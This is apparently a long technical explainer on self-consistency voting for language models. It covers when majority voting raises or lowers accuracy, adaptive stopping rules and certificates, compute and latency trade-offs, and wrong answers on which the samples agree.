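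Suppose the correct answer still has a 40% chance on each sample, but one wrong answer has a 45% chance and the remaining 15% is spread over answers that rarely repeat. A vote of five samples is right about 45% of the time, slightly better than a single sample, because the scattered errors rarely win. But the common wrong answer is slightly more likely than the correct one, so adding more samples eventually makes it win more often. Accuracy is about 29% with 101 samples and keeps falling towards zero as more are added.

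Majority voting tends to suit problems with numerical answers, because the wrong samples can be split among many different numbers. It is riskier on yes-or-no questions, where all the wrong samples give the same answer.

### Why accuracy can rise and then fall

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* states that accuracy "improves monotonically with N", but in the half-and-half column of the table, accuracy peaks at 11 votes and is slightly lower with 41 than with one. With more votes, it approaches 0.50, the share of questions on which the right answer is the most common.

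Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, explained this rise and fall. Take an odd number of votes, N = 2m − 1, and add two more. They can only change the result if the first N were split by a single vote. They turn a loss into a win if the right answer was one vote behind and both new samples are right, and they do the opposite if it was one vote ahead and both are wrong. Subtracting the two probabilities gives the change in accuracy:

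C(2m − 1, m) × [p(1 − p)]ᵐ × (2p − 1)

For p = 0.70 this is a gain proportional to 0.4 × 0.21ᵐ, and for p = 0.40 it is a loss proportional to 0.2 × 0.24ᵐ. The gain starts out larger but shrinks faster, because a question with p = 0.70 is further from an even split and its majority answer settles after fewer votes. The gain exceeds the loss up to m = 5, the step from 9 votes to 11. After that, the loss on the hard questions is larger.

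Setting the gain equal to the loss gives the formula that Chen and colleagues derive for the best number of votes, when a share α of the questions has success probability p₁ and the rest have p₂:

N* = 2 ln[ (α / (1 − α)) × (2p₁ − 1) / (1 − 2p₂) ] / ln[ p₂(1 − p₂) / (p₁(1 − p₁)) ]

For the mixture in the table, this is about 10.4, and the exact peak is at 11, the nearest odd number. Accuracy can also fall first and then rise, as it did in simulations with p₁ = 0.65 and p₂ = 0.10, because the majority answers to the hard questions settled first.

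Chen and colleagues also saw accuracy rise and then fall in real data as they increased the number of GPT-3.5 calls from 2 to 1,000. They used 500 claims from AVERITEC, a fact-checking test with four possible verdicts. On one claim, the model gave the right verdict 67% of the time, so more calls made the vote more reliable. On another, it gave the right verdict 34% of the time and one particular wrong verdict 56% of the time, so more calls made that wrong verdict more likely to win. Accuracy still rose and then fell when they asked the model to judge each answer and counted only those it accepted.

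GPT-3.5 is an old model, and the location of the peak depends on the mix of questions, so these curves don't carry over to other systems. But the same arithmetic applies whenever a model's most common answer to some of the questions is wrong. An improvement from one vote to five on your own test questions is therefore no evidence that forty votes will do better than five.

### The founding experiment

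Wang and colleagues tested self-consistency on four model families from 2022 or earlier, with 40 samples per question. They averaged the results over ten runs and compared them with greedy decoding of a single chain of thought. The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after voting on three of their tests. StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no questions that require several steps of reasoning from everyday knowledge. The GPT-3 row is for the later of the two versions they tested.

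| Model | GSM8K | AQuA | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| UL2-20B | 4.1 → 7.3 | 23.6 → 26.9 | 53.3 → 54.9 |
| LaMDA-137B | 17.1 → 27.7 | 17.7 → 26.8 | 65.4 → 67.8 |
| PaLM-540B | 56.5 → 74.4 | 35.8 → 48.3 | 75.3 → 81.6 |
| GPT-3 (code-davinci-002) | 60.1 → 78.0 | 39.8 → 52.0 | 73.4 → 79.8 |

The method became famous for raising accuracy on GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic problems, by 18 percentage points without any training or labels. The weakest model gained least. Its accuracy was only 4%, and at that level the right answer is seldom common enough to win a vote, even when the wrong answers are widely spread.

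Voting made little or no difference on some tasks. When the model had to join the last letters of four words, UL2-20B got none right with either greedy decoding or the vote, and LaMDA stayed at 8.2%. When it had to track a coin through several flips, UL2 went from 50.4% to 50.5%. Its answers were right about as often as guesses, and taking the majority of guesses does not make them more accurate.

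In the tests that Wang and colleagues plotted, LaMDA's accuracy kept rising up to 40 samples, with most of the gain coming early. They suggest starting with 5 or 10 samples. They also found that the model more often answered correctly when more of its samples agreed, so low agreement can serve as a warning that the answer may be wrong.

### What voting buys with newer models

Newer models make far fewer errors on these tests, so voting has less to correct. Loo (2025) tested voting on two of Google's Gemini 2.5 models in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*. On MATH-500, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 98% of the time with one chain, 99.2% with three and 99.6% with fifteen. The smaller Flash-Lite gained 0.4 points on HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several documents, going from 1 chain to 20. Token use grew nearly in proportion to the number of chains. Flash-Lite's accuracy on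 MATH-500 peaked at around ten chains and dropped slightly beyond fifteen.

These differences amount to only a few questions. Loo used 250 questions for Flash-Lite, so 0.4 points is one question. If Pro also had 250, its 1.6 points are four questions, with a 95% confidence interval from about zero to three points. Loo also had a second model read the reasoning chains and choose the most consistent answer instead of counting votes, so the study tests a variant of self-consistency.

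Loo attributes the decline to extra chains adding noise to problems the model already solves. But on such problems, a counted vote only becomes more reliable as votes are added. The decline has to come from questions where the most common answer is wrong, from the model that chooses the final answer, or from chance, which is hard to rule out with 250 questions.

I still trust Loo's broader point because it needs little evidence. A model that is already right 98% of the time can gain at most two percentage points. Whether those points are worth fifteen times the tokens depends on how serious an error is. Going from 98% to 99.6% removes four out of five errors, which would justify the extra tokens in some medical or financial uses if the improvement held up on a larger test.

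Larger gains are still possible where a model's answers vary more, but recent results are mixed. In *Does Self-Consistency Improve the Recall of Encyclopedic Knowledge?*, Hoshino, Honda and Zhang split MMLU into questions that need symbolic reasoning and questions that need remembered facts, and found that voting consistently helped on both. *Rating Roulette* (2025) compared language models' grades of texts with human judgements. The majority grade from three runs was more accurate than a single run on average, and for DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3 it was more accurate than the best of the three.

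*Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found that voting over up to 20 samples changed results on 200 radiology questions by at most one point under each test condition. Giving the models a short explanation written by a clinician who knew the answer raised average accuracy from 73.5% to 94.1%. No real system would have such an explanation, but the comparison suggests that the models' main problem was missing information, which more samples can't provide.

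Small models make many errors that voting could correct, but their votes are less dependable. Besides the Qwen model described earlier, Yang and colleagues tested the one-billion-parameter Gemma-3-1B. Voting over five samples raised its accuracy on GSM8K from 37.5% to 44.5%, helping on 11% of problems and hurting on 4%. Gemma's answers were more concentrated than Qwen's. Averaged over both tests, its five samples contained 3.0 different answers and the most common one took 58% of the votes, compared with 3.8 answers and 42% for Qwen.

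With 200 problems per test, Gemma's seven-point gain has a 95% interval of about ±5 points, so it is probably real. Qwen's 1.5-point gain on GSM8K has an interval of nearly ±7 points, and its compressed version's three-point loss on MATH-500 has one of nearly ±5, so neither can be distinguished from zero. The study is good evidence that voting changes many individual answers, some from wrong to right and others from right to wrong, but weak evidence that it makes any of these models worse overall. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that voting harms small models on most hard science questions.

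Small test sets can also make voting look more helpful than it is. *CausalOdyssey* (2026) describes a system that suggests diagnoses for patients with rare diseases. On one group of 40 patients, a vote of three raised the share with the right disease ranked first from 27.5% to 42.5%, a difference of six patients. Over all four groups, more than 1,100 patients, the share fell from 35.3% to 34.9%, and the developers left the vote out. An earlier test on another group, in which the system chose among 10 candidate diseases instead of 30, had shown a gain of 4.3 points, but that gain vanished in the larger test.

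Voting did help in *Mind the Gap* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system to protect online organisations whose members vote on proposals that software then carries out. A language model compares each proposal's description with what its code would do and flags any mismatch. On 144 labelled proposals, a single pass caught 93.2% of the mismatches, and a vote over three, five or seven passes caught 97.7%. The F1 score, which combines the share of mismatches caught with the share of flags that are correct, was 0.812 with one pass, 0.843 with three, 0.839 with five and 0.835 with seven. The differences between three, five and seven passes are too small to be meaningful on 144 proposals.

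Changing the prompt raised F1 far more than voting did. Asking GPT-4o directly whether the code did anything hidden gave an F1 of 0.529. Making it find a supporting passage in the description for every action raised the single-pass score to 0.812. Each pass cost 1.6 cents, and because the passes ran in parallel, the wait was about nine seconds however many were used. Cai and colleagues use five passes in the deployed system because the results are slightly more stable, although they note that three are essentially as accurate.

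## How many samples to draw, and when to stop

A fixed number of samples is too many for some questions and too few for others. If each sample is right 95% of the time, a majority vote of three is right more than 99% of the time, so the other 37 samples in a vote of 40 add almost nothing. If each sample is right 55% of the time and all the wrong samples agree, even a vote of 41 is right only about 74% of the time. You can't tell in advance which kind of question you have, but you usually can after the first few samples.

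### Stopping once the leader is probably ahead

Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Sample Step by Step*, proposed Adaptive-Consistency, which checks the votes after every sample:

1. Draw a sample and add its answer to the count.
2. Take the votes for the leading answer, v₁, and for the runner-up, v₂.
3. Compute the probability that the leader really is the more common of the two.
4. Stop if this probability exceeds 0.95 or if the number of samples reaches a cap, such as 40. Otherwise, draw again.

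For step 3, let θ be the leader's true share of the samples that give either of the top two answers. Before any votes, we treat every θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely (a uniform prior). After the votes, the probability density of θ is proportional to θ^v₁(1 − θ)^v₂, so θ follows a Beta(v₁ + 1, v₂ + 1) distribution. The leader is truly ahead if θ is above one half.

After four unanimous samples, the density of θ is 5θ⁴, and the probability that θ exceeds one half is 1 − 0.5⁵ = 0.969, so sampling stops. Three unanimous samples give only 0.938, which is too low to stop. With one dissenting vote, a five-to-one split also gives 0.938, so sampling stops only at six to one, which gives 0.965.

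| Votes for the runner-up | Votes the leader needs | Probability that the leader is ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.969 |
| 1 | 6 | 0.965 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.967 |
| 3 | 9 | 0.954 |
| 4 | 11 | 0.962 |
| 5 | 12 | 0.952 |

The required lead grows from four votes to seven, whereas simpler rules stop at a fixed lead. The calculation uses only the votes for the top two answers. Aggarwal and colleagues also tried comparing the leader with every answer seen so far, but this gave similar results and took much longer to compute.

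The method was tested on 17 sets of reasoning and programming problems. GPT-3.5-Turbo needed an average of 10 samples per question instead of 40, and its accuracy fell by 0.2 points. The weaker Vicuna-13B, whose accuracy was about 54%, needed an average of 21.7 samples, with no loss of accuracy. These models are old, and the reduction depends on how often a model's samples agree, so it has to be measured again for each system.

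Even with a 0.95 threshold, the rule can miss the most common answer more than 5% of the time. If two answers are almost equally common, the first four samples all give the slightly rarer one about 6% of the time, and each later check is another chance to stop on it. This may reduce accuracy only slightly, since the rarer answer in a near tie is sometimes right, but it matters if you want to state an error rate.

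### How fast the error falls

*Optimal Self-Consistency for Efficient Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Feng, Alonso and Odonnat, 2025) derives how the error of a vote shrinks as samples are added, first for one question and then for a set of questions.

Suppose the right answer is the most common one, with probability p₁, and the runner-up has probability p₂. Let N₁ and N₂ be their votes after N samples. For any number s above 1, the quantity s^(N₂ − N₁) is at least 1 whenever the runner-up ties or wins, so the chance of that happening is at most the quantity's average value. Each sample multiplies that average by p₁/s + p₂s + (1 − p₁ − p₂). This factor is smallest when s = √(p₁/p₂), and there it equals 1 − (√p₁ − √p₂)². Therefore

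chance that the runner-up ties or wins ≤ (1 − m)ᴺ ≤ e^(−mN), where m = (√p₁ − √p₂)²

Feng and colleagues call m the *margin*. If the right answer has probability 0.45 and the runner-up 0.05, m is 0.2 and the bound halves with every 3.5 samples. If the runner-up has 0.40, m is about 0.0015 and the bound halves with about every 470 samples. The runner-up's probability therefore matters as much as the right answer's. When a wrong answer is the most common, the chance of getting the right one falls with more samples by the same law.

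The bound overstates the error but predicts roughly how fast it falls as votes are added. On a two-answer question with p₁ = 0.7, going from 21 votes to 41 cuts the exact error by a factor of six or seven, and the bound predicts a factor of just under six. Feng and colleagues estimated margins from 100 samples per question, and these correlated with the measured speeds at 0.86 to 1.00 across four combinations of model and test.

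The error on each question falls exponentially, but the average error across a set of questions falls much more slowly. With N samples per question, questions with margins well above 1/N are settled, and most of the remaining error comes from questions with margins below about 1/N. When the gap p₁ − p₂ is small, the margin is proportional to the square of the gap. If the gaps are spread evenly near zero, the share of questions with a margin below 1/N is therefore proportional to 1/√N. The average error follows the same power law, so halving it takes four times as many samples.

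This law describes the error on questions whose most common answer is right. Whole tests also include questions whose most common answer is wrong. On these tests, Feng and colleagues found that the error on free-response problems consistently followed a power law, approaching a limit above zero. On multiple-choice tests, the error often fell and then rose, as in Chen and colleagues' experiments.

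### Dividing a budget among many questions

If you knew every margin, you could choose the best number of samples for each question. One more sample on a question with margin m reduces its error by roughly m·e^(−mN), so you would keep sampling until that gain fell to some common value λ. This gives

N = ln(m/λ) / m

and no samples for questions with m below λ. With λ = 0.01, a question with a margin of 0.9 gets 5 samples, one with 0.2 gets 15, one with 0.05 gets 32, and one with 0.005 gets none, because the samples do more good elsewhere. Under the 1/√N law, this allocation makes the average error fall in proportion to 1/N instead.

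Nobody knows the margins in advance, so Feng and colleagues designed Blend-ASC to infer them from the votes so far. It handles all the questions together and gives each new sample to a question whose answer is still uncertain. It ranks the questions from least to most certain in two ways. The first, R₁, uses Adaptive-Consistency's probability that the leading answer is really behind. The second, R₂, uses the Beta density at an exact tie, θ = ½, multiplied by the number of possible answers minus one. A stopping rule based on R₂ needs close to the fewest samples possible when the tolerated error is tiny, but it is conservative early on. With two possible answers and a tolerated error of 5%, it requires eight unanimous samples, while Adaptive-Consistency requires four.

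At step t of a total budget of T samples, Blend-ASC samples the question with the lowest value of

(1 − t/T)R₁ + (t/T)R₂

so it relies on the first ranking early and the second one late. It passes over any question that already has more than 16 times the average number of samples, which stops a few near ties from using up the budget.

Feng and colleagues measured how many samples each method needed to match plain voting with 64 samples per question. At temperature 0.8, Blend-ASC needed between 6 and 26, depending on the model and test, which was on average 6.8 times fewer than plain voting. Adaptive-Consistency, adapted to a fixed budget, needed 5.9 times fewer. At temperature 1.0, the reductions fell to 3.1 times for Blend-ASC and 2.6 times for Adaptive-Consistency. To match plain voting with 128 samples, Blend-ASC needed 6.9 times fewer samples at temperature 0.8 and 4.0 times fewer at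 1.0.

These figures cover only questions whose most common answer is right. When the most common answer is wrong, Blend-ASC also reaches it sooner. The method needs a batch of questions to divide the sampling budget among, so it suits labelling a data set overnight better than answering users as they arrive. *PETS* also varies the number of samples by question, after a short warm-up stage.

### The answer after infinitely many samples

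With infinitely many samples, a vote always returns the model's most common answer. Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada (2026), in *Best-of-∞*, treat accuracy in this limit as the target and try to approach it with less compute. On the AIME 2025 competition problems, a single sample from GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, was right about 76% of the time, and a vote of five about 85%. They estimated the limit at 90%, using at least 80 samples per problem. Adding more samples to a vote of five could therefore raise accuracy by about five points, but not by the ten more needed to reach 100%.

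Their stopping rule differs from Adaptive-Consistency in allowing for answers that have not appeared yet. It uses a *Dirichlet process* prior, which after n samples still gives probability α/(α + n) to new draws from outside the observed answers. With their setting of α = 0.3, that is 7% after four samples and 3% after ten. A computer then draws 1,000 possible answer distributions that fit the votes and counts the share P in which the current leader is the most common answer. Sampling stops when the *Bayes factor*, a measure of the evidence for the leader,

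s × P / (1 − P)

reaches a chosen threshold, where s is the number of different answers seen so far. In their experiments, they added one to each vote count to make the rule stop sooner. With that adjustment, three unanimous samples give a Bayes factor of about 90 and four give about 200.

On MATH-500, GPT-OSS-20B with an average of 3 samples matched a fixed vote of 10, and an average of about 10 matched a fixed vote of 100. The reduction in tokens was smaller, because the rule stops early mainly on easy questions, where replies are short anyway. Komiyama and colleagues prove that the rule returns the most common answer with probability 1 as the threshold and the cap grow without limit, provided there is no tie, but the proof gives no error rate for any particular threshold.

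### Certificates that stay valid however often you look

Some uses need a stated error rate. An ordinary significance test provides one if you fix the number of samples in advance and check the result once, but checking after every sample and stopping at the first significant result raises the error rate. An *anytime-valid* test keeps its error rate however often you check.

Imagine betting that answer r is more common than answer a, starting with one unit of money. On each sample you stake a fraction λ of what you have. If the sample gives r, your money grows by a factor of 1 + λ, and if it gives a, it shrinks by a factor of 1 − λ. Any other answer leaves it unchanged. After N(r) and N(a) votes, you have

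(1 + λ)^N(r) × (1 − λ)^N(a)

If r is no more common than a, you can't expect to gain, and by Ville's inequality the chance that your money ever reaches 1/ε is at most ε. This limit covers the whole run, so you can check your money after every sample without raising that chance above ε.

*CITE* (Ota, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) turns this bet into a test of whether a chosen answer r is the model's single most common one. The test splits the allowed error ε equally among three parts: the bet against the runner-up, averaged over several values of λ; a lower limit on r's probability; and an upper limit on the probability of any answer that has not appeared. It stops when the bet reaches 3/ε (60 for ε = 0.05) and the lower limit exceeds the upper one. At ε = 0.05, an unseen answer could still have a probability of up to 35% after 12 samples and 12% after 50. If every sample so far has given r,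 there is no runner-up to bet against, and only the two limits matter.

You have to choose r before looking at the samples that the test will use. You can simply draw a few samples, take the most common answer as r, and start a fresh count. *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) avoids choosing r in advance by running a separate bet for each answer as it appears and dividing the allowed error among the bets. This version can certify an answer whose probability is more than half.

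The Martingale Majority Certificate, an earlier method from *Certified Self-Consistency* (Cordero-Encinar and Duncan, 2025), also requires an absolute majority, which is much harder to reach when wrong answers are widely spread. In Gui and colleagues' example with twelve scattered wrong answers, no answer has a majority. In a simulation that Ota and colleagues designed to resemble language-model answers, CITE certified the most common answer in 93% of runs within 512 samples, while the majority certificate succeeded in at most 0.2%, even with 2,048. The two methods hardly differ when answers are concentrated. On emergency medicine questions, CITE certified at least 98% of Qwen3-30B's most common answers after an average of about 12 samples.

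A CITE certificate means that, with a limited chance of error, r is the model's most common answer to this prompt at these settings. It is not evidence that r is correct. On question C from the example table, CITE would certify the wrong answer after about a dozen samples.

The guarantee also assumes independent samples. Some systems save tokens by generating the start of a solution once and sampling several continuations from it. According to *Realized versus Population Reliability* (2026), a certificate then applies to the most common answer from that start, which may differ from the model's most common answer across different starts.

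Identifying the model's most likely answer takes many samples when the top two are close, because the number needed grows with the inverse square of the gap between their probabilities. *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for this number, which is exact only for very small errors. For four answers with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, it gives about 420 samples for an error of 5%. The paper's method needs fewer samples because it uses the probabilities the model gives to all the options at the end of each chain, instead of counting only the option it picks. In the example, the number could fall to about 31 if every chain ended with those same probabilities, but it would not fall at all if every chain ended with all the probability on one option. On a corrected version of MMLU with three small open models, the method used 46% to 96% fewer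 chains than rules that count answers. It requires a fixed list of options and access to the model's probabilities.

### Tokens and waiting time

Checking after every sample saves tokens but makes each call wait for the one before. A vote with a fixed number of samples can run all its calls at once, so it may finish sooner while using several times as many tokens. Drawing in batches is a compromise. If you draw four samples at once and the most common answer has probability 95%, all four give it 81% of the time and you can stop. The batch has to finish before you count, because the first replies to arrive are the shortest and not a fair sample.

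In *Slim-SC*, Hong, Guo and colleagues (2025) measured the average tokens and seconds per question for two open reasoning models on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four answer options. They compared plain voting with early stopping, which draws chains in batches until a whole batch agrees, and with their own method, Slim-SC.

| Method | R1-Distill-14B: accuracy | Tokens | Seconds | QwQ-32B: accuracy | Tokens | Seconds |
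|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chain | 58.8% | 7,000 | 112 | 64.4% | 8,000 | 157 |
| Plain vote | 63.0% | 421,000 | 536 | 66.8% | 119,000 | 312 |
| Early stopping in batches | 62.0% | 262,000 | 876 | 66.0% | 26,000 | 315 |
| Slim-SC | 62.5% | 278,000 | 296 | 64.6% | 95,000 | 250 |

With R1-Distill, early stopping used 38% fewer tokens than the plain vote but took 63% longer. With QwQ, it used 78% fewer tokens and took about the same time, so the delay depends on how soon the batches agree. The plain vote took two to five times as long as one chain, even though its chains ran in parallel. This was partly because it could finish only when the slowest chain did, and wrong chains tend to be longer.

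Slim-SC starts all the chains together and stops redundant ones before they finish. Every three seconds, it splits the new text into separate thoughts at words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". It then embeds each thought with a small model and compares it with the thoughts in the other chains. If two thoughts are nearly identical (cosine similarity above about 0.98), it stops one of the two chains, either at random or, in the version shown in the table, the one with more repetitive reasoning. It waits about a minute before stopping any chains, because most begin by restating the problem.

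Removing near-duplicates also changes the vote. Among R1-Distill's most similar pairs of chains, both chains were wrong in 45% of pairs, both were right in 30%, and only one was right in 25%, so pruning tended to remove more wrong votes than right ones. On a test where right chains resemble each other more, it could do the opposite. The remaining votes are no longer independent samples, so the stopping rules and certificates above don't apply to them.

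Slim-SC cut the waiting time for R1-Distill by 45% with no clear loss of accuracy. For QwQ, it cut the waiting time by 20%, but accuracy fell by 2.2 points, almost to the level of a single chain. That loss is uncertain because accuracy varied by one or two points between runs, but a team considering pruning should still compare it with a plain vote over fewer chains.

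## When the samples agree on a wrong answer

Stopping rules and certificates can establish which answer a model gives most often, but not whether it is right. Many systems nevertheless accept an answer when most samples match, and pass the other questions to a person or a larger model. Agreement is weak evidence of correctness, and on hard questions a large majority can be wrong about as often as a small one.

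### How often a large majority is wrong

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested agreement as a measure of confidence on 265,000 answers from GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions, mini and nano. Fifty-three members of a graduate computer science course drew 50 samples per question at temperature 1. The questions came from GPQA Diamond and AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers up to 999. Most prompts asked for an answer directly, but one group also ran mini with a chain of thought. The table gives results for GPQA Diamond.

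| Model and prompt | Average agreement | Accuracy of the vote | Votes with at least 80% agreement | Share of those that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano, direct | 76% | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, direct | 80% | 52% | 59% | 39% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, chain of thought | 79% | 58% | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1, direct | 89% | 48% | 77% | 48% |

GPT-4.1's samples agreed with each other the most, but it was no more accurate than mini. When at least 80% of its samples matched, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time (95% interval 40 to 56%), only slightly below its 52% error rate over all questions. Agreement was a better sign of accuracy when mini reasoned before answering, with an error rate of 28% at high agreement and 42% overall.

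Across twelve combinations of model, prompt and test, the rank correlation between the samples' agreement and whether the vote was correct ranged from 0.20 to 0.59, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect ordering. GPT-4.1 had the lowest correlation on each test.

The course data have several weaknesses. Participants wrote their own prompts and may have shared code, and nobody recorded the exact model versions. Ding therefore repeated part of the test with recorded versions, one fixed prompt and 20 samples on each of 48 questions. GPT-4.1 again had higher agreement than mini (89% against 82%) but the same accuracy (48%). Some apparent errors may also be mistakes in the answer key, since every model consistently chose the same unlisted answer to at least one question.

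A smaller check on three Claude models, with ten samples per question, gave similar results. When at least 80% of the samples agreed, Claude Opus 4.7 was wrong 36% of the time and the mid-sized Sonnet 4.6 was wrong 20% of the time. The check used only 48 questions, so the exact rates are uncertain, but they suggest that an agreement threshold chosen for one model may not suit another.

Many of the errors persisted when other people asked the same question. On 28% of the GPQA questions, every participant who ran GPT-4.1 got a confident error, meaning the samples had at least 80% agreement but no more than 30% of them were right.

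Part of the agreement on multiple-choice questions comes from the order of the options. Ding put the options of 48 questions into two new random orders and drew 50 samples for each. The majority chose the same answer, regardless of its letter, in every order on only 35% of questions for mini and 56% for GPT-4.1. Mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29% and GPT-4.1's from 46% to 39%, although the intervals overlap. Both models chose D too rarely in every order, but that alone can't explain the fall in accuracy, because the right answers were spread evenly over the four letters in the original order.

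Agreement was still useful for deciding when to stop sampling. In a simulation on the stored answers, stopping once the samples agreed cut the number of samples by 60% without changing the error rate. Agreement was less useful for choosing between models. Passing low-agreement questions up from nano to mini and GPT-4.1 gave at most 36% accuracy, compared with 40% for always using mini.

### Harming most questions while raising the average

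Bahuguna's *When Self-Consistency Backfires* measured the effect of voting on each question separately. The study drew 64 samples for each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond from two small models without built-in reasoning. It was pre-registered, meaning Bahuguna used 47 questions to form hypotheses and fixed the pass marks before analysing the other 151.

A vote over 64 samples was less likely to be right than a single sample on 56.6% of all questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Voting still raised average accuracy, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

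Many small losses and a few large gains can produce this combination. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 20% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time. Voting lowers its accuracy on that question from 20% to almost zero. Across three such questions, the losses total about 60 percentage points. On a fourth question, the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and each of three wrong answers 20% of the time, and voting raises its accuracy by about 55 points. Average accuracy over the four questions hardly changes, although voting lowers accuracy on three of them.

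The high rates of harm mostly reflect how hard the test is for these models. Qwen's vote was wrong on about 63% of questions, and voting does harm on nearly every question whose most common answer is wrong, so a harm rate of 56.6% is close to what you'd expect. Llama's result is even less surprising because its single-sample accuracy was only just above the 25% expected from guessing.

If a system could tell which questions voting would hurt, it could use a single sample for those. Using the answer key to choose the best number of samples for each question would give an accuracy of 48.6% for Qwen and 44.0% for Llama. These ceilings are a few points too high because the same samples were used both to make the choice and to measure its accuracy. Bahuguna tested two gates that choose without the key, and neither came near the ceiling.

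The agreement gate draws eight samples, returns their most common answer if at least six match, and otherwise votes over 64. For both models, its accuracy was within 0.2 points of always voting over 64. A larger difference was unlikely, because when six of eight samples match, a vote over 64 will usually return the same answer. The gate reduced the average number of samples from 64 to 40 for Qwen and 46 for Llama.

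The entropy gate measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. It averages this over every token in four chains, accepts their most common answer if the average is low, and otherwise votes over 64 chains. At least for Qwen, the gate had almost no effect on accuracy, which was within 0.1 points of both a single sample and the full vote. Each chain was about 600 tokens long and only one of those tokens was the answer, so the average mostly measured how predictable the prose was.

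### Errors that repeat in every sample

When an answer wins 80% of the votes, the dissenting votes are a sign that it may be wrong, but some wrong answers win every vote. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent if the greedy answer and all 15 further samples, drawn at temperature 0.5, are wrong and have the same meaning. Question C in the example table shows an error of this kind.

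Tan and colleagues counted self-consistent errors, where a model's samples agree on a wrong answer, in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, using science and trivia questions. Errors that varied between samples were much rarer in larger models, but self-consistent errors were about as common or slightly more common. Larger models were therefore wrong less often, but when they were wrong, their samples were more likely to agree. Tan and colleagues suggest that common misconceptions in the training data or biases from later training might be responsible, but they didn't test either explanation.

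The next experiment tested methods for detecting errors and scored each by *AUROC*, the probability that the method rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. One method, *semantic entropy*, groups samples by meaning and measures how widely they are spread over the groups. For Llama-3.1-8B on the science questions, its AUROC was 0.88 on errors that varied between samples and 0.46 on self-consistent errors.

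A score near or below chance follows almost directly from the definition of self-consistent errors. These errors don't vary in meaning, while some right answers do, so a method based on variation tends to rate the errors as safer than right answers.

Methods that use the model's internal activations do better, but they also detect self-consistent errors less reliably than varying ones. One such method is a *probe*, a small classifier trained to recognise errors from those activations. On the same model and questions, a probe scored 0.92 on varying errors and 0.79 on self-consistent ones. Adding a probe that read a second model's activations while that model processed the answer raised the score on self-consistent errors to 0.87. The second model helps because models often don't repeat each other's errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions where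 Qwen2.5-14B had a self-consistent error.

### How reasoning changes the wrong answers

Models that reason at length before answering are usually more accurate, but their wrong answers may also agree more often. Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one can't show whether reasoning is the cause, because the two also differ in training and often in size. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) avoids this problem by using Qwen3, whose reasoning can be turned on or off without changing the weights. The main comparison used Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, with eight samples per question on five tests.

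Althoubi's *collision index* is the probability that two wrong samples for the same question, picked at random, give the same answer. If n samples are wrong and nₐ of them give the wrong answer a, then

C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

where the sum runs over the different wrong answers. Suppose a model answers the bicycle problem eight times. Two samples give the right answer, 25, while four give 40, one gives 35 and one gives 45. Six samples are wrong, so

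C = (4 × 3 + 1 × 0 + 1 × 0) / (6 × 5) = 12/30 = 0.4

and 40 wins the vote by four to two. If the six wrong samples all gave different answers, C would be 0 and the right answer would win with just two votes. If all six gave 40, C would be 1.

The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B. AMC is another mathematics competition, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. The last two columns give the share of questions on which fewer than half of the samples were right.

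| Test | C, reasoning off | C, reasoning on | Mostly wrong, reasoning off | Mostly wrong, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 11.4% | 3.4% |
| AIME | 0.14 | 0.26 | 79.8% | 17.0% |
| AMC | 0.22 | 0.25 | 30.5% | 6.0% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.65 | 0.77 | 47.0% | 33.9% |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.60 | 0.75 | 21.4% | 15.0% |

Turning reasoning on raised the collision index on all five tests for both models, by a median of 0.13. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B gave 339 different answers on MATH-500, down from 522.

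With reasoning on, the models made errors on fewer questions. Those questions were probably harder, which might have raised the index by itself, so Althoubi repeated the comparison using only questions that each version got wrong at least twice. The index was still higher with reasoning in all nine comparisons that had enough questions. Several of the differences could be due to chance, so the main evidence is that they all point in the same direction. The results come from two models in one family.

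A higher collision index makes it harder for correct samples to win a vote when they are in the minority. But reasoning also reduced the share of questions on which most samples were wrong, from 36.9% to 13.6% on average over the ten comparisons.

The two effects roughly cancelled in overall accuracy. On MATH-500, voting over eight samples instead of using one raised accuracy by 1.1 points for four reasoning models and 3.5 points for four models without reasoning. But the reasoning models had fewer errors to correct, and voting removed about a quarter of the errors in both groups. On questions where one to three of the eight samples were right, voting gave the right answer 9.8% of the time with reasoning and 14.4% without. The collision index predicts a difference in this direction, but there were too few such questions to rule out chance.

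These results don't justify turning reasoning off. On AIME, a single sample from Qwen3-8B was right 72% of the time with reasoning and 19% without it, and reasoning used about three times as many tokens. Voting over eight samples without reasoning uses eight times as many tokens as a single sample, and it raised accuracy by less than five points on average.

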